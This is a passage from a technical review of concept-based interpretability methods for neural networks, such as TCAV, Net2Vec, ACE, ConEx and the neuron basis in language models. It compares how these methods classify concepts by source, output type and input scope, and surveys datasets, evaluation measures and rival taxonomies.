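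*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation listing all those in use would be far too long to read. These results are consistent with Cammarata's estimate, which concerns what a neuron means, not how many are active.

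*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on texts about the password cracker John the Ripper and on texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix unrelated subjects, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". The low rate doesn't show that each neuron contributes only one concept overall, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different texts without contributing both at once.

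They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Nicolson and colleagues found less agreement between layers for concept vectors in image networks. This may be because all layers of a transformer add to the same residual stream, but the two studies also measured different things.

These results can be reconciled with Net2Vec, because a unit may have a clear meaning without covering a whole concept. For example, if three neurons respond to huskies, poodles and beagles respectively, each is easy to describe but detects only a third of the dogs in a set of pictures split equally among the three breeds. A weighted sum of all three detects every dog. Cammarata similarly reports that a small image network has a single neuron for cars, while a larger one has many neurons for specific kinds of car. Fong and Vedaldi give an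 example of the opposite mismatch, a channel that seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Its meaning is plausible but too broad for any one of the three animals.

If this explanation is right, single neurons should work fairly well as detectors, but not as well as combinations of neurons fitted on labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found this when detecting harmful text. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the chosen neurons did about as well as trained methods.

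The case for using single neurons is stronger against sparse autoencoders than against labelled directions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of the model's computations as autoencoder features do. Neurons also need no extra training and don't change with a random seed the way autoencoder features do. An analyst who wants to detect a particular concept still has good reason to fit a weight for each unit.

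Methods based on directions also face the problem that a direction need not have the same meaning at every strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single steering vector trained to make a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt constructed these vectors to behave this way, so they do not show that ordinary concept vectors do. TCAV's derivative covers only an infinitely small step along a direction, so its result may not hold for a larger step.

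## Which combinations exist and which are missing

A concept model's output type usually determines most of its input scope, as Schwalbe's four tables of methods show. The tables have 29 rows, some of which combine several similar papers. Of these rows, 21 have full or partial supervision, counted here as predefined concepts, and 8 have none.

| Output type | Full layer | Window | One cell | One channel |
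|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 9 predefined, 3 mined | 1 mined | – | – |
| Mask | 1 predefined | 2 predefined | 4 predefined, 1 mined | 1 mined |
| Centre point | – | 1 predefined, 2 mined | – | – |
| One of several values | 1 predefined | – | – | – |
| Number | 1 predefined | – | – | – |
| Any | 2 predefined | – | – | – |

Excluding the two methods that accept any label, the table has 27 rows. Fifteen give one answer for the whole image, and 14 of these use the full layer. The other 12 give answers about places in the image, as masks or centre points, and 11 of these use something smaller than the full layer. So 25 of the 27 rows pair whole-image answers with the full layer or location answers with a smaller scope. If output type and scope were unrelated, we would expect (15 × 15 + 12 × 12)/27 ≈ 14 such rows.

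Concept source has no comparable link with output type. Methods give answers about places in eight of the 19 rows with predefined concepts and in four of the eight rows with mined concepts. However, eight rows with mined concepts are too few to detect anything but a strong link.

The rows are not independent, however, because many of these methods descend from TCAV or Net2Vec and kept the original's output type and scope. This makes the pattern look stronger than it would if the 27 methods had been designed separately, but there are also practical reasons for it.

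### Why output type and scope go together

A mask needs a value for every position. In a layer with 7 by 7 positions and 512 channels, a linear model that computed each of the 49 values from all 25,088 activations would need 1,229,312 weights. A model that applies the same weights at every position needs 512. The larger model would also need examples of the concept at every position.

A yes-or-no output from one cell only shows whether the concept is present at that location. To get an answer for the whole image, the analyst has to combine the cells, for instance by taking the highest score. The result depends on the whole layer, so the method is then a full-layer method.

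Labels matter too. *Probing the Probes* separates their effect from that of the weights in an experiment that fitted linear models for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet50, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Some models learned from whole-image labels and others from outlines, and each type had one version with separate weights for each position and one with the same weights everywhere. The last column of the table gives the share of the positive evidence for a concept that came from inside its outline.

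| Labels and weights | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, separate weights | 83% | 55% | 16.1% |
| Whole image, shared weights | 85% | 57% | 18.6% |
| Outlines, separate weights | 63% | 59% | 23.1% |
| Outlines, shared weights | 73% | 61% | 22.5% |

The labels affected where the evidence came from more than the weights did. Models trained on outlines were clearly worse at classifying ordinary images, but slightly better when the background gave no hints. No model did well in that test, where guessing scores 50%. The values in the last column are hard to judge on their own, because a map that spread its evidence evenly would score the share of the image that the concept covers.

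The same paper trained classifiers without any examples of the concept, to show how much whole-image classifiers rely on things that accompany it. For "horse", the positive examples were images without horses that an ordinary classifier had mistaken for horse images. Over all 148 concepts, these classifiers averaged 74% accuracy on the real concept, compared with 81% for ordinary ones. The concept vectors from the two kinds of classifier had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. A mask derived from an ordinary full-layer vector may therefore highlight the pasture along with the horse.

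### Masks from a full-layer model

Only one row combines a mask with the full layer. It belongs to CLM, which uses the heatmap of a yes-or-no model as a mask. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, tried two ways of computing the heatmap:

- The perturbation version slides a black square, 30 pixels wide, across the image in steps of 10 pixels and records how the concept score changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels requires about 400 passes through the network.
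- The gradient version keeps only the activations with the largest weights in the concept vector and computes how sensitive they are to each pixel. It repeats this 15 times with random noise added to the image and combines the results, either by averaging their squares or by taking their variance.

Lucieri and colleagues tested both kinds of map on artificial images designed to resemble the problems of skin-lesion diagnosis. In each image, small shapes, which were the concepts, overlapped inside a larger one. In the best of three networks, the perturbation maps covered 68% of the concept's area on average, and more than 80% for most of the shapes that determined the class. The gradient maps covered only 38% and 36%. The best intersection over union was 26%, partly because the test marked the top 2% of pixels in every map. If a shape fills 1% of the image, even a perfect map scores only 50%.

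Lucieri and colleagues conclude that more complex networks represent the concepts better, and the maps did improve with complexity. But in their table, concept accuracy is 86% for the simplest network and 73% for the most complex one. They don't explain this discrepancy. Either the maps and the accuracies measure different things, or the table contains an error.

The celebrity photographs had no outlines of the concepts, so the maps were judged by eye. The map for "lipstick" highlighted the lips, but the one for "sideburns" never picked out sideburns, only beards in general. The concept classifiers for facial hair were all more than 80% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the mistake. These maps may be more useful for checking a concept vector than for outlining a concept.

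This row is an exception only if calculations made after the concept model's output count as part of the model. If they are a separate step, as they are for the TCAV score, the concept model outputs yes or no and the mask comes later. The only remaining exception would then be Interpretable CNNs, which Schwalbe lists as giving yes-or-no outputs from a window. This method trains each filter to respond in only one place, on the assumption that each part of an object occurs once per image. A strong response therefore shows both that the part is present and where it is, so the method could almost as well be listed under centre points.

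The separate step need not be expensive, because the score of a linear full-layer model is already a sum over positions. *Probing the Probes* uses this to draw a map directly. With w and a as the weights and activations at one cell, b as the constant and 49 cells, the cell's contribution is

contribution = w·a + b/49,

and the 49 contributions add up exactly to the score. In the earlier example of a 2 by 2 map, where the model had learned only from concepts at the top left, the weights were (1, 0, 0, 0) and the constant was −2, so each cell gets −0.5 of the constant. If the concept is at the top left with a response of 4, the contributions are 3.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If it is at the bottom right, all four are −0.5 and the map is blank. The map is a correct account of the model, but the model has learned where its examples were.

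*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the concept vector over positions. The vector is the difference between the mean activations of concept images and random images. In the small example, it is (4, 0, 0, 0), which averages to 1 for the single channel. Applying that weight at every cell gives a value of 4 at the bottom right, so the map now shows where the concept is. People need to label only whole images, yet each map value depends on one cell.

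The method worked moderately well in a test with known answers. De Santis and colleagues trained a network on pictures with a coloured letter pasted in at random places. For the letter C, the overlap between map and letter was 0.43, measured by a threshold-free version of intersection over union. A bright square with a letter on it is an easy concept, so this result is not directly comparable with the 26% above.

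*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) uses such masks to mark features that a network should ignore, such as rulers and plasters in photographs of skin or pacemakers in chest X-rays. The method fits the concept vector to each channel's maximum over all positions, traces the resulting score back to the pixels, and turns the heatmap into a mask with an automatic threshold. Experts then don't have to outline each ruler by hand, and other methods can use the masks to train the network to ignore the rulers. The paper points out that some artefacts cannot be localised, such as the slight colour shift that a different scanner produces. Even a better method would therefore not produce a sensible mask for that colour shift.

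### Cropping before the network

ACE has the same output type and scope as TCAV in the tables, but it can show where a concept is. The analyst knows where each segment came from, so colouring in the segments that belong to a cluster produces a mask. None of the three questions covers this difference.

Each cell of an activation map carries some information from its surroundings, so a window of the map is not equivalent to a crop of the image. Cropping removes both misleading context, such as the pasture around a horse, and useful context, such as the shoulders below a head. Methods also differ in whether they enlarge the pieces, as ACE does, or keep them in place, as HU-MCD does. The classification could record these choices with a fourth question about which part of the image the network receives.

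Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine three scopes in one method. A language model proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and an image model that finds objects from a text description outlines them. Concepts that turn up in fewer than 15% of a class's images, or that cover too little of the object, drop out. For the standard ImageNet dataset, 3,602 remained. ConEx then does the following:

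1. It passes only the outlined segments through the network.
2. It computes a concept vector from the full layer, as the difference between the means for segments with and without the concept.
3. It averages this vector over positions and applies it at each cell to produce a map.

"Segment", "full layer" and "one cell" are all correct answers to the question of what the concept model sees, depending on the step.

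Using segments seems to help. When Elisha and colleagues replaced their vectors with ones built from whole images, as in Visual-TCAV, both of their faithfulness measures got worse, with the insertion score falling from 59.2 to 57.0 and the deletion score rising from 8.3 to 10.6. They also asked 58 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts. People chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, which works on cells of the activation map. Grobrügge and colleagues had also found that ACE did better than MCD. They attribute the weakness of MCD's maps to the grid, whose blocks need not follow object boundaries.

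### The gaps of 2022

Schwalbe ended the review by calling for more work on non-linear models for predefined concepts, and on masks and centre points for mined ones. Some work on each of these combinations already existed at the time, and they have developed very differently since.

**Non-linear models for predefined concepts.** Of the 21 predefined rows, 13 use a linear model and two more are linear around each image. The rest include two clustering methods (SeVec and CME) and three neural networks. Concept activation regions, which use a kernel, appeared later in 2022, and *Probing the Probes* cites 2023 work by Bai and colleagues on concept explanations without the linear assumption. These methods fill the gap for yes-or-no answers from the full layer. Lee and colleagues warn that non-linear models make the link between concept and network harder to interpret, which may explain why linear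 models still dominate.

UPerNet is the only neural network in the tables that produces masks for predefined concepts, and it is built to do so from the start. Applying a kernel to single cells of a finished network would be a natural next step. There would be enough data, since 100 outlined images provide 4,900 labelled cells. None of the newer methods described above applies a kernel this way, though a wider search might find one that does.

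**Mined masks.** In 2022 the tables had only two methods of this kind, non-negative matrix factorisation and the visualisation of single channels. The gap has since closed, because CRAFT, MCD, HU-MCD and sparse autoencoders applied to each cell of an image network all show where a mined concept occurs. There is still no good way to score the results. Intersection over union needs a correct outline, and no one has drawn one for a concept that had no name before the analysis. Researchers have to ask people whether the regions make sense, or look for a labelled concept that happens to match.

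**Mined centre points.** This category had two rows in 2022, ProtoPNet and Explanatory Graph. ProtoPNet is a network that compares windows of its activation map with prototypes it learns during training. Explanatory Graph analyses networks that are already trained, looking for parts that keep a consistent position relative to larger parts. Lee and colleagues list several successors to ProtoPNet, including versions that share prototypes between classes, but Explanatory Graph has had no comparable line of successors.

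Centre points are difficult to find without labels, which normally show where one instance ends and the next begins. A method without labels needs some other assumption, such as that each part occurs once. Schwalbe suggested following objects through a video, since things that move independently are probably separate. Lee and colleagues proposed a similar use of motion in 2024 and knew of no one who had applied it to the activations of trained video networks.

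HU-MCD may offer an easier way to count instances of a concept. Its segments come from a model that separates individual objects, so an analyst could take the center point of each segment assigned to a concept and count the points. The count would be wrong whenever the segmentation splits one head into two pieces, but the method would be worth trying for an engineer who wants to count pedestrians.

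### Which empty combinations are worth filling

Most of the combinations marked with a dash in the first table are not among the gaps that Schwalbe named. Some of them would be useful, some exist under another heading, and some make little sense.

| Combination | Worth having? | Example or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined, number, one cell | yes | distance to whatever is at each place, learned from depth measurements |
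| Predefined, one of several values, one cell | yes | the material at each place |
| Predefined, position, full layer | if the concept occurs exactly once | the nose in a portrait |
| Predefined, yes or no, one cell | rarely for images, often for text | a classifier on the last token |
| Mined, several numbers | yes | a concept represented by a subspace |
| Mined, one of several values | yes, but difficult | nothing shows which clusters belong together |
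| Mined, numeric labels | no | the labels would define the concept |

Broden, the image collection made for Network Dissection, already includes labeled outlines of 32 materials. An analyst can fit a separate mask for each material, but these masks may contradict one another, as separate yes-or-no answers about shape may.

CME predicts the horizontal and vertical position of a shape from the full layer, so this combination is not really missing, although the tables list CME under "one of several values". Predicting one position works because every image contains a single shape. In an image with two pedestrians, there would be no single correct position to predict.

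A mined concept with numeric labels is almost a contradiction, because if somebody fits a vector to measurements, such as the area of cell nuclei, the concept was predefined. A mined concept can still have a numeric output, since factorisation and sparse autoencoders give graded scores, and an analyst can check afterwards whether a score rises with nuclear area. The combination of mined concepts and numeric output looks empty only because Schwalbe calls the output type the "label type" and so doesn't distinguish the labels from the output.

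Discovering a concept with several values is hard. K-means gives each segment exactly one of 25 values, but these are unrelated patterns such as fur, grass and sky. To discover "shape", a method would have to identify "square", "ellipse" and "heart" as alternatives to one another, and "red" as something else. The fact that two patterns never occur together is only weak evidence that they are alternatives, because unrelated patterns such as "heart" and "traffic light" may never occur together either.

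There has been more progress on concepts that need several numbers. The paper that introduced the invertible network suggested in 2020 that the network could mine concepts if training only required the groups of entries to be independent. MCD and HU-MCD now represent each mined concept by a subspace, although they score it with a single number.

Research on text has weakened the link between output type and input scope the most. A yes-or-no answer about a whole image from one fixed cell would be of little use, but Kantamneni and colleagues classified whole texts from the activations of the last token alone. In 2022 no method gave a yes-or-no answer from a single position, but this is now routine in research on language models.

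Many methods for convolutional networks compute a mask one cell at a time, but this combination remains open for vision transformers. De Santis and colleagues expect maps based on single patches to be less reliable in transformers because attention mixes information between patches. Elisha and colleagues build concept vectors for transformers by averaging the tokens that overlap a segment, but use them only to explain whole classes. These vectors matched new segments of the same concept less well than vectors from a ResNet50 did (average cosine similarity of 0.53 compared with 0.68). Both groups leave locating concepts in transformers to future work.

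## What the classification is good for, and how rival schemes divide the field

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, expect a taxonomy to give beginners an overview, help practitioners choose a method, and point researchers to untried combinations. Practitioners have the most demanding needs because they also have to find data for the method and compare it with the alternatives.

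### Choosing a method

The engineer with the pedestrian detector knows the concept and can't change the network, so the choice is limited to post-hoc methods for predefined concepts. The output type depends on the purpose. A yes-or-no answer per image is enough to find out whether a layer encodes heads. But the engineer also wants to find heads where the detector reported no person, and in a street scene with five people, a "yes" doesn't show whose head was found. Locating the heads requires a mask, or centre points if the engineer has to count them.

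With a mask, the engineer can test the rule "a head implies a person" at each place in the image. Schwalbe describes work by Roychowdhury and colleagues that turns logical rules into fuzzy ones, which accept scores between 0 and 1. In one common version, the truth value of this rule is min(1, 1 − h + p), where h is the head score and p the person score. If h is 0.9 and p is 0.2, the truth value is only 0.3, and the engineer has probably found a missed pedestrian.

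Masks usually go with a small input scope, so the three questions lead to Net2Vec, or to its variant with a window if single cells have too little context. This result is sensible because Schwalbe adapted Net2Vec to large object detectors in 2021 and used "head" as an example. The questions don't determine which layer to use. Rabold and colleagues chose the layer that encoded each concept best. The engineer also has to test the finished model, and can check whether helmets confuse it by comparing its performance on images with and without helmets. This requires example images but no concept model for "helmet".

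*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) offers a decision tree for the same purpose, with at most three questions per user. The engineer answers that the model is fixed and that labelled concepts exist, then chooses between explanations that relate a concept to a class and explanations that relate it to units of the network. Net2Vec is on the second branch, where somebody who wants to locate the head in the picture might not look for it. The survey counts "concept visualisation" as a kind of explanation, but the tree doesn't offer it as an option. The survey's post-hoc methods all explain classifiers, so the engineer would also have to look elsewhere for a version that works on detectors.

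An engineer who followed Poeta and colleagues' tree without labelled examples of heads would end up at the mining methods, which may never find the concept "head". Yet Poeta and colleagues also mention Text2Concept, which uses CLIP to derive concept vectors from written descriptions. The tree has a category for concepts that a language model supplies, but it covers only networks with built-in concepts.

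When a clinician suspects that a scan classifier relies on an unknown shortcut, nobody can label examples of it, so the concept has to be mined. The output type is hard to choose in advance, because a mask would reveal a marker that one hospital puts in the corner of its scans, but a slight colour difference between two scanners has no particular location to mark. The clinician should therefore try both a method that maps its concepts, such as matrix factorisation, and one that sorts whole scans into groups. If a map points to the marker, the clinician can collect scans with and without it and treat it as a predefined concept, or cover it up and check whether the diagnosis changes.

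In the decision tree, the clinician's answers lead to a single category of seven mining methods. Neither scheme has a question about whether a method can separate correlated concepts, though this could decide the choice among the seven. If the hospital with the marker also treats sicker patients, the marker and the disease tend to occur together, and PCA may mix them. Poeta and colleagues describe two methods by Leemann and colleagues that provably recover the underlying concepts in controlled settings, even when the concepts are correlated. Disjoint Mechanism Analysis requires each concept to affect a separate part of the input, which fits a marker in the corner. Independent Mechanism Analysis only requires the concept vectors to be at right angles. A colour difference affects every pixel, so only Independent Mechanism Analysis could apply to it, if either method does.

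A hospital that can retrain the classifier has more options. ProtoPDebug, for example, works on networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. It shows experts the training images that activate each prototype most strongly. The experts mark the prototypes that represent shortcuts, and further training penalises the network for using them. Yan and colleagues built a similar system for skin cancer that lets doctors rewrite the model's decisions as logical rules. It uses both human-labelled concepts and automatically extracted ones, such as dark corners and dense hair. A hospital's options depend heavily on whether the model can change, so Poeta and colleagues are right to put that question first.

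### Finding data

The output type also limits the choice of dataset, because the labels have to be at least as detailed as the output. An analyst can calculate a centre point, an area or a yes-or-no label from an outline, but can't recover an outline from a yes-or-no label. Schwalbe's overview of image datasets includes the format of the concept labels, so analysts can match datasets to output types.

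| Dataset | Images | Concept labels | Suitable output types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 63,305 | 1,197 classes, mostly with outlines; whole-image labels for scenes | mask, position, yes or no, area |
| MS COCO body parts | 118,287 | outlines of nine body parts, computed from marked points | mask, position, yes or no |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 40 yes-or-no facial attributes, five facial landmarks | yes or no, position |
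| CUB (birds) | 11,788 | 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 part positions | yes or no, position |
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape, size, orientation and position | one of several values, number |

Broden is the most versatile of these. It combines five older collections, and its labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, more than the stated total of 1,197, possibly because some labels belong to more than one type. Some classes have only ten examples, far too few to fit thousands of weights. A revised version, Broden+, drops colours and rare classes, merges similar classes, and has at least 20 examples of each of its 1,002 classes. The five collections also have labels for different things, so an image from the texture collection may show an unlabelled head. An analyst who treats every image without a head label as a negative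 example will include some heads among the negatives.

For the engineer, Broden's object parts are a better starting point than MS COCO's body parts, if Broden's pictures are similar enough to the detector's street scenes. MS COCO has more pictures of people and at least 40,000 examples of each body part, but its nine parts (eyes, noses, ears, arms, legs, wrists, ankles, shoulders and hips) don't include heads. Using eyes, noses and ears to approximate heads would miss many people seen from behind.

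Poeta and colleagues estimate that labelling new data takes up to C × N labels for C concepts and N images. For a dataset of CUB's size, that is 312 × 11,788, or about 3.7 million. Labelling each concept once per species would take only 62,400 labels for the 200 species. (The survey gives the reduced number as images times classes, apparently by mistake.) But every bird then gets the typical values for its species, even if it is unusual. Poeta and colleagues warn that correcting a concept for such a bird may improve the prediction only if the user enters the typical value, even though it is wrong for that bird.

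Measured quantities are the hardest labels to find. None of the datasets in Schwalbe's overview has them as its main concept labels, though an analyst can derive areas from outlines. Poeta and colleagues list a collection of animal pictures with 85 numeric attributes. They also include data other than images, such as CEBaB, a set of more than 15,000 restaurant reviews with labels for aspects such as food and service. The list omits label formats, so readers can't tell from it whether CUB has outlines.

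### Comparing methods fairly

Suppose a TCAV classifier detects heads with 90% accuracy and a Net2Vec model has an intersection over union of 0.4. These numbers do not show which model is better. To compare the models, the engineer can reduce the mask to a yes-or-no answer, for instance "yes" if the model marks any cell, and score both on the same images. The threshold then needs adjusting, because each additional cell is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 49 cells independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the mask model will wrongly answer "yes" for 1 − 0.99⁴⁹ = 39% of images without a head, which would make even a good model look poor.

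Other measures carry over more easily between classes of method, each under its own conditions.

| Measure | Predefined against mined | Different output types | Different input scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intersection over union, R² | only if a mined concept matches a label | only after reducing both to the simpler output | yes, on the same images |
| TCAV score | yes | yes, if each concept has a direction | after copying a cell's vector to every position |
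| Completeness | yes | if a predictor can use the outputs | yes |
| Matching regions to concepts, by people | yes | only if the method shows regions | yes |

The TCAV score works for mined concepts, and ACE already uses it for them, because it requires only a direction and the network's derivatives. Completeness applies to a whole set of concepts, so it doesn't measure whether one model of "head" is better than another. Poeta and colleagues list two related measures: the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the correct prediction, and the smallest set whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

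Measures with the same name may also differ. Poeta and colleagues' appendix has two definitions of completeness. One is how well a set of concepts can reproduce the network's predictions, and the other is how well a concept covers the images of a class. Purity can mean that a concept occurs in only one class, or that images with the concept score higher than images without it. Sarkar and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how well the concepts predict the correct answer, but concepts could do this well even if the explained network works quite differently.

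Comparisons of scores from tests with people are also informative only within one study. ACE scored 99% in its odd-one-out test, but only 43% and 58% in the two studies that asked people to match regions to concepts. The studies also used different images and networks.

A newer approach tests concept scores regardless of how a method produces them. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) change regions of an image and record how much each concept's score shifts. They then train a surrogate, a model made up of many small decision trees, to predict the shifts from the changes, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. For example, if a "lesion" score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when one region is hidden but only to 0.88 when another is hidden, the surrogate should learn that the first region matters most.

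ConceptSMILE assesses attribution accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, stability and consistency. Mollapour and colleagues applied it to photographs of the retina and compared concepts from MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, with concepts from a vision-language model. MedSAM located concepts more accurately, and the surrogate predicted their shifts with an R² of 0.85. The vision-language model did better on faithfulness for blood vessels and on stability under some image artefacts. Neither was better overall, which is a good reason to report the measures separately. Because the surrogate predicts the concept's score, not the diagnosis, a high R² does not show that a diagnosis depends on the concept.

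### Three rival schemes

The nine categories of Poeta and colleagues are the end points of their decision tree. Three cover post-hoc methods: supervised ones that relate concepts to classes, supervised ones that relate concepts to units, and unsupervised ones. The other six cover models with built-in concepts, grouped by whether the concepts are labelled, mined, partly labelled or generated by a language model. The labelled and mined groups are divided further. The survey also describes each method along 14 dimensions (miscounted in the text as 13), including the type of data, the network's task, whether explanations are local or global, and whether the code is public.

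*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) organises methods by how they represent and discover concepts. Representations may be single units, vectors, prototypes or symbols, and some are hierarchical, so that "dog" and "cat" both belong to "animal". Methods may discover concepts during or after training. Knab and colleagues cover only bottleneck models, which they divide by module (input, concept, output and training). The table shows where three familiar methods belong in each scheme.

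| Scheme | TCAV | Net2Vec | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwalbe | predefined, yes or no, full layer | predefined, mask, one cell | mined, yes or no, full layer |
| Poeta and colleagues | post-hoc, supervised, concept to class | post-hoc, supervised, concept to unit | post-hoc, unsupervised |
| Gupta and Narayanan | representation: vector | representation: vector | discovery: image segments, after training |
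| Knab and colleagues | outside the scheme | outside the scheme | outside the scheme |

Poeta and colleagues separate TCAV from Net2Vec by what the user learns, which Schwalbe's three questions don't cover. This matters for Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method by Zhou and colleagues. Like TCAV, it fits linear classifiers for labelled concepts, but it then breaks down the evidence for a class into those concepts. Suppose the class weights are (3, 2, 1) and the two concept vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The weights equal three times the first vector plus twice the second, with a remainder of (0, 0, 1). For an image with activations (2, 1, 4), the first concept contributes 6 to the class score, the second 2 and the remainder 4, for a total of 12. The user learns how much of the score the concepts fail to explain, which a TCAV score can't show. Schwalbe discusses such calculations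 as applications of a concept model, so someone who relies on the three questions alone would miss this difference.

Leaving out output type and input scope also hides differences between methods. Regression Concept Vectors would be in the same category as TCAV, so a pathologist with measurements of cell nuclei could not tell from the category which of the two can use them. The survey records whether a method handles regression, but this refers to the network's task, not the concept. It also puts all post-hoc mining methods in one category, whether they work on enlarged segments, as ACE does, or on single feature-map cells, as ICE does.

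Gupta and Narayanan group together methods that work quite differently. Their vector category includes the causal concept effect, which changes the concept in the image and needs no concept vector. ACE and ICE both discover concepts and represent them (ACE represents each by a cluster centre), but they list ACE only under discovery and ICE only under representation. Their scheme therefore amounts to two overlapping lists, and a method's place on one doesn't determine its place on the other.

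On the other hand, their survey covers concepts that don't clearly fit the other schemes. Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts unknown to people, including dynamic concepts, which exist only in a sequence of states. "Accelerating" is an everyday example. They looked for sparse vectors that satisfy a set of constraints describing the concept, then used chess positions to teach each concept to another program. They counted a concept as teachable if that program then chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often on new positions. A concept model for "accelerating" needs activations from several moments, and none of Schwalbe's input scopes covers this.

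Within its narrower range, the scheme of Knab and colleagues matches Schwalbe's questions most closely. Concept source corresponds to semantics and grounding, and output type corresponds roughly to the form of the concept activations. The closest match to input scope is whether the encoder produces one flat vector or a structured representation, with separate parts for objects, patches or segments. A flat vector typically supports only concepts for the whole image, while a structured representation can tie a concept to a region. Only 19 of the survey's 108 papers use structured representations.

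### How well the schemes hold up

A classification is easier to use if its questions are independent, clear enough that different readers answer them the same way, and about the methods themselves. Knab and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues' survey of 36 bottleneck models for mixing parts of the architecture with challenges and evaluation. A similar objection applies to the scheme by Poeta and colleagues, which records whether a paper comes with code or introduces a new metric. Readers can learn little from either about how the paper's method works.

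Several schemes use criteria that are not independent of each other. In Poeta and colleagues' overview of post-hoc methods, all nine supervised methods have "symbolic" concepts and all seven unsupervised ones have an "unsupervised basis", so the concept type adds no information beyond whether a method is supervised. Schwalbe's output type and input scope are also closely linked, but the few exceptions are informative. Some of Poeta and colleagues' categories also overlap. GNN-CI, a method for graph networks, relates concepts to both units and classes, but their decision tree requires users to choose one.

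The best test of clarity would be to give several readers the same papers and written questions, then measure how often their answers agree. Two existing surveys, one by Schwalbe and one by Poeta and colleagues, allow a rough check. They classify 11 of the same methods and agree on whether the concepts are built in or post-hoc for ten of them. Given how often each survey uses the two labels, they would agree on about 51% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.91 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement. The surveys also agree on supervision if CME, which Schwalbe calls semi-supervised, counts as supervised. These results are encouraging, but most of the methods are well known, the later survey may have drawn on the earlier one, and neither comparison covers output type or input scope.

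CME is the exception because it involves two models, the original network and an imitation that predicts from concepts. Schwalbe calls CME post-hoc because the original network stays the same. Poeta and colleagues treat it as a model with built-in concepts because of the imitation. Both classifications are reasonable, so anyone classifying CME has to specify which model they mean.

The schemes differ more on newer methods. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, take concept vectors either from labelled images in another dataset or from a text encoder. Poeta and colleagues call these models supervised, while Knab and colleagues discuss them among methods that discover concepts without annotations. Sawada and Nakamura's model combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so Poeta and colleagues call it a hybrid. Knab and colleagues' table lists human labels as the only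 source of both the semantics and the grounding of its concepts.

Even a single survey may be inconsistent. Knab and colleagues write that a model by Patrício and colleagues combines continuous and discrete scores, but list it as purely discrete in their table. Poeta and colleagues describe how CRAFT visualises its concepts, yet their table lists no visualisation for it. These may be slips, but they suggest that readers should check a method's description before relying on its category.

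No scheme can show whether an explanation is faithful, because methods in the same category can differ in faithfulness and a single method can give different results on different data. TCAV stays in the same category when an analyst switches from ADE20k to Pascal images, although its concept vectors may then point in almost unrelated directions. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated. Poeta and colleagues describe attacks by Brown and Kvinge that leave an image's classification unchanged but alter its explanation, for instance by making corgis seem important for recognising a honeycomb, or stripes unimportant for recognising a zebra. The attacks worked even when the attacker had only a substitute model and no direct access to the network.
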